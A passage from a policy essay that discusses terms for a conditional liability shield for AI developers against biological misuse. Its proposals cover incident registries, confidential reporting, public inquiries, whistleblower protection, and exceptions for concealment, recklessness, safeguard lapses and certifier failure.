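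A registry of incidents and near misses could collect some of the same facts before anyone dies. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes one for work that combines AI and biology. It would build on existing systems, such as the federal program that oversees laboratories handling dangerous pathogens and toxins. The paper focuses mainly on accidents, but a registry could also record misuse, such as a user getting dangerous answers by disguising the questions.

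People might report their own mistakes if doing so gave them some protection, as it does in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers, who send in tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes their names, and reporting gives them limited protection from penalties. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want a voluntary version for AI at NIST, with compulsory reporting for severe incidents. A July 2026 Illinois law already requires frontier developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS.

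CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because news of a chatbot's invented medical code doesn't help an attacker. In biology, though, a description of how someone got past a filter could teach others to do it, so a biological registry would need restricted access, with only summaries for the public. It would also need a rule on the use of reports in lawsuits. Developers would report less if victims could use the reports in court, but a company could hide evidence by reporting it if the law protected everything a report mentioned. The best rule would probably keep the report itself out of court but leave the original emails and records available.

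After an attack, a public inquiry could reveal some of what a trial would. The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes obtained one of Boeing's internal surveys. But such inquiries happen only if politicians want them. A law that shields developers from liability could require an inquiry after any attack that involved an advanced model, with the power to demand documents and question staff under oath. It should also require developers to keep records of suspicious use for several years so that investigators can examine them.

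Registries and inquiries both depend on people willing to report what they know. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A shield law could extend that protection to contractors and outside auditors, who may be the first to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. It should also name an official with the right security clearance to receive reports, so that nobody has to choose between staying silent and publishing dangerous biological information. These measures matter more under a shield because victims may need an insider's evidence to show that a company has forfeited its immunity.

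### Terms that keep a shield conditional

Exceptions make a liability shield less certain and so less valuable to a developer. In the worked example, full immunity is worth $150 million a year to the developer, and the first safeguard costs $100 million. If exceptions left the developer with a 3% chance of having to pay after an attack, the shield would still be worth $141 million. The developer would refuse the deal only if that chance rose above about one in six, because the shield would then be worth less than the safeguard costs.

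The exception for concealment should add very little legal risk for an honest company, since a company can control whether it lies. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, would give developers a presumption of care if a licensed auditor had verified their systems. According to CSIS, victims could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the auditor about something important, or hidden a serious risk that it discovered after the audit.

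That list leaves out recklessness. A developer that ignored an obvious danger without lying about it could apparently keep its protection. Under Ball's plan, developers would lose protection for recklessness or gross negligence. This is better for the public but gives developers less certainty, because a jury would judge their conduct after a disaster. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by listing examples of recklessness, such as switching off a biological classifier to save money or ignoring an urgent warning from an auditor.

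Protection should also end when a safeguard lapses. If it ended automatically, a software fault that disabled a filter for an hour could expose a company to a $50 billion judgment. A short grace period would help, provided that the company reported the fault and limited access to the model until it was fixed. The company should still compensate victims of an attack that got through during the fault, because only the company could have prevented the fault. It could not eliminate this small risk, but it would have a reason to install a backup.

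Under Ball's rule, all of a certifier's clients lose protection if the certifier fails, which is the condition developers have the least control over. Giving companies with clean records 90 days to find a new certifier would remove much of the uncertainty this creates, while still discouraging them from choosing a lax one.

An expiry date lets lawmakers reconsider the shield, but it makes investments that take years to recover riskier. After paying for the first safeguard, the developer gains $50 million a year from immunity. If the shield also required a one-time security upgrade costing $400 million, the developer would need eight years to recover the money, so a five-year shield would not persuade it to upgrade. The law should also cover models released before the shield expires. One fair rule would protect the developer against claims over misuse before the expiry date, even if people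 fell ill afterwards, and leave it liable for later misuse.

A duty to fix new faults would replace some of the incentive that immunity takes away, but it is the hardest term for a developer to budget for. In the example, the developer could spend up to $50 million a year on repairs before it would be better off giving up the shield. If the law required only "reasonable" repairs, victims and developers would argue over much the same question as in an ordinary negligence case. A more predictable rule would require the developer to report each serious fault to its certifier, which would specify a repair and a deadline. A developer that made the repair on time would keep its protection.

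Developers cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A liability shield that requires developers to fix faults should therefore exclude open-weight models, or protect their developers only if an evaluator has found before release that the models are safe even with their safeguards removed.
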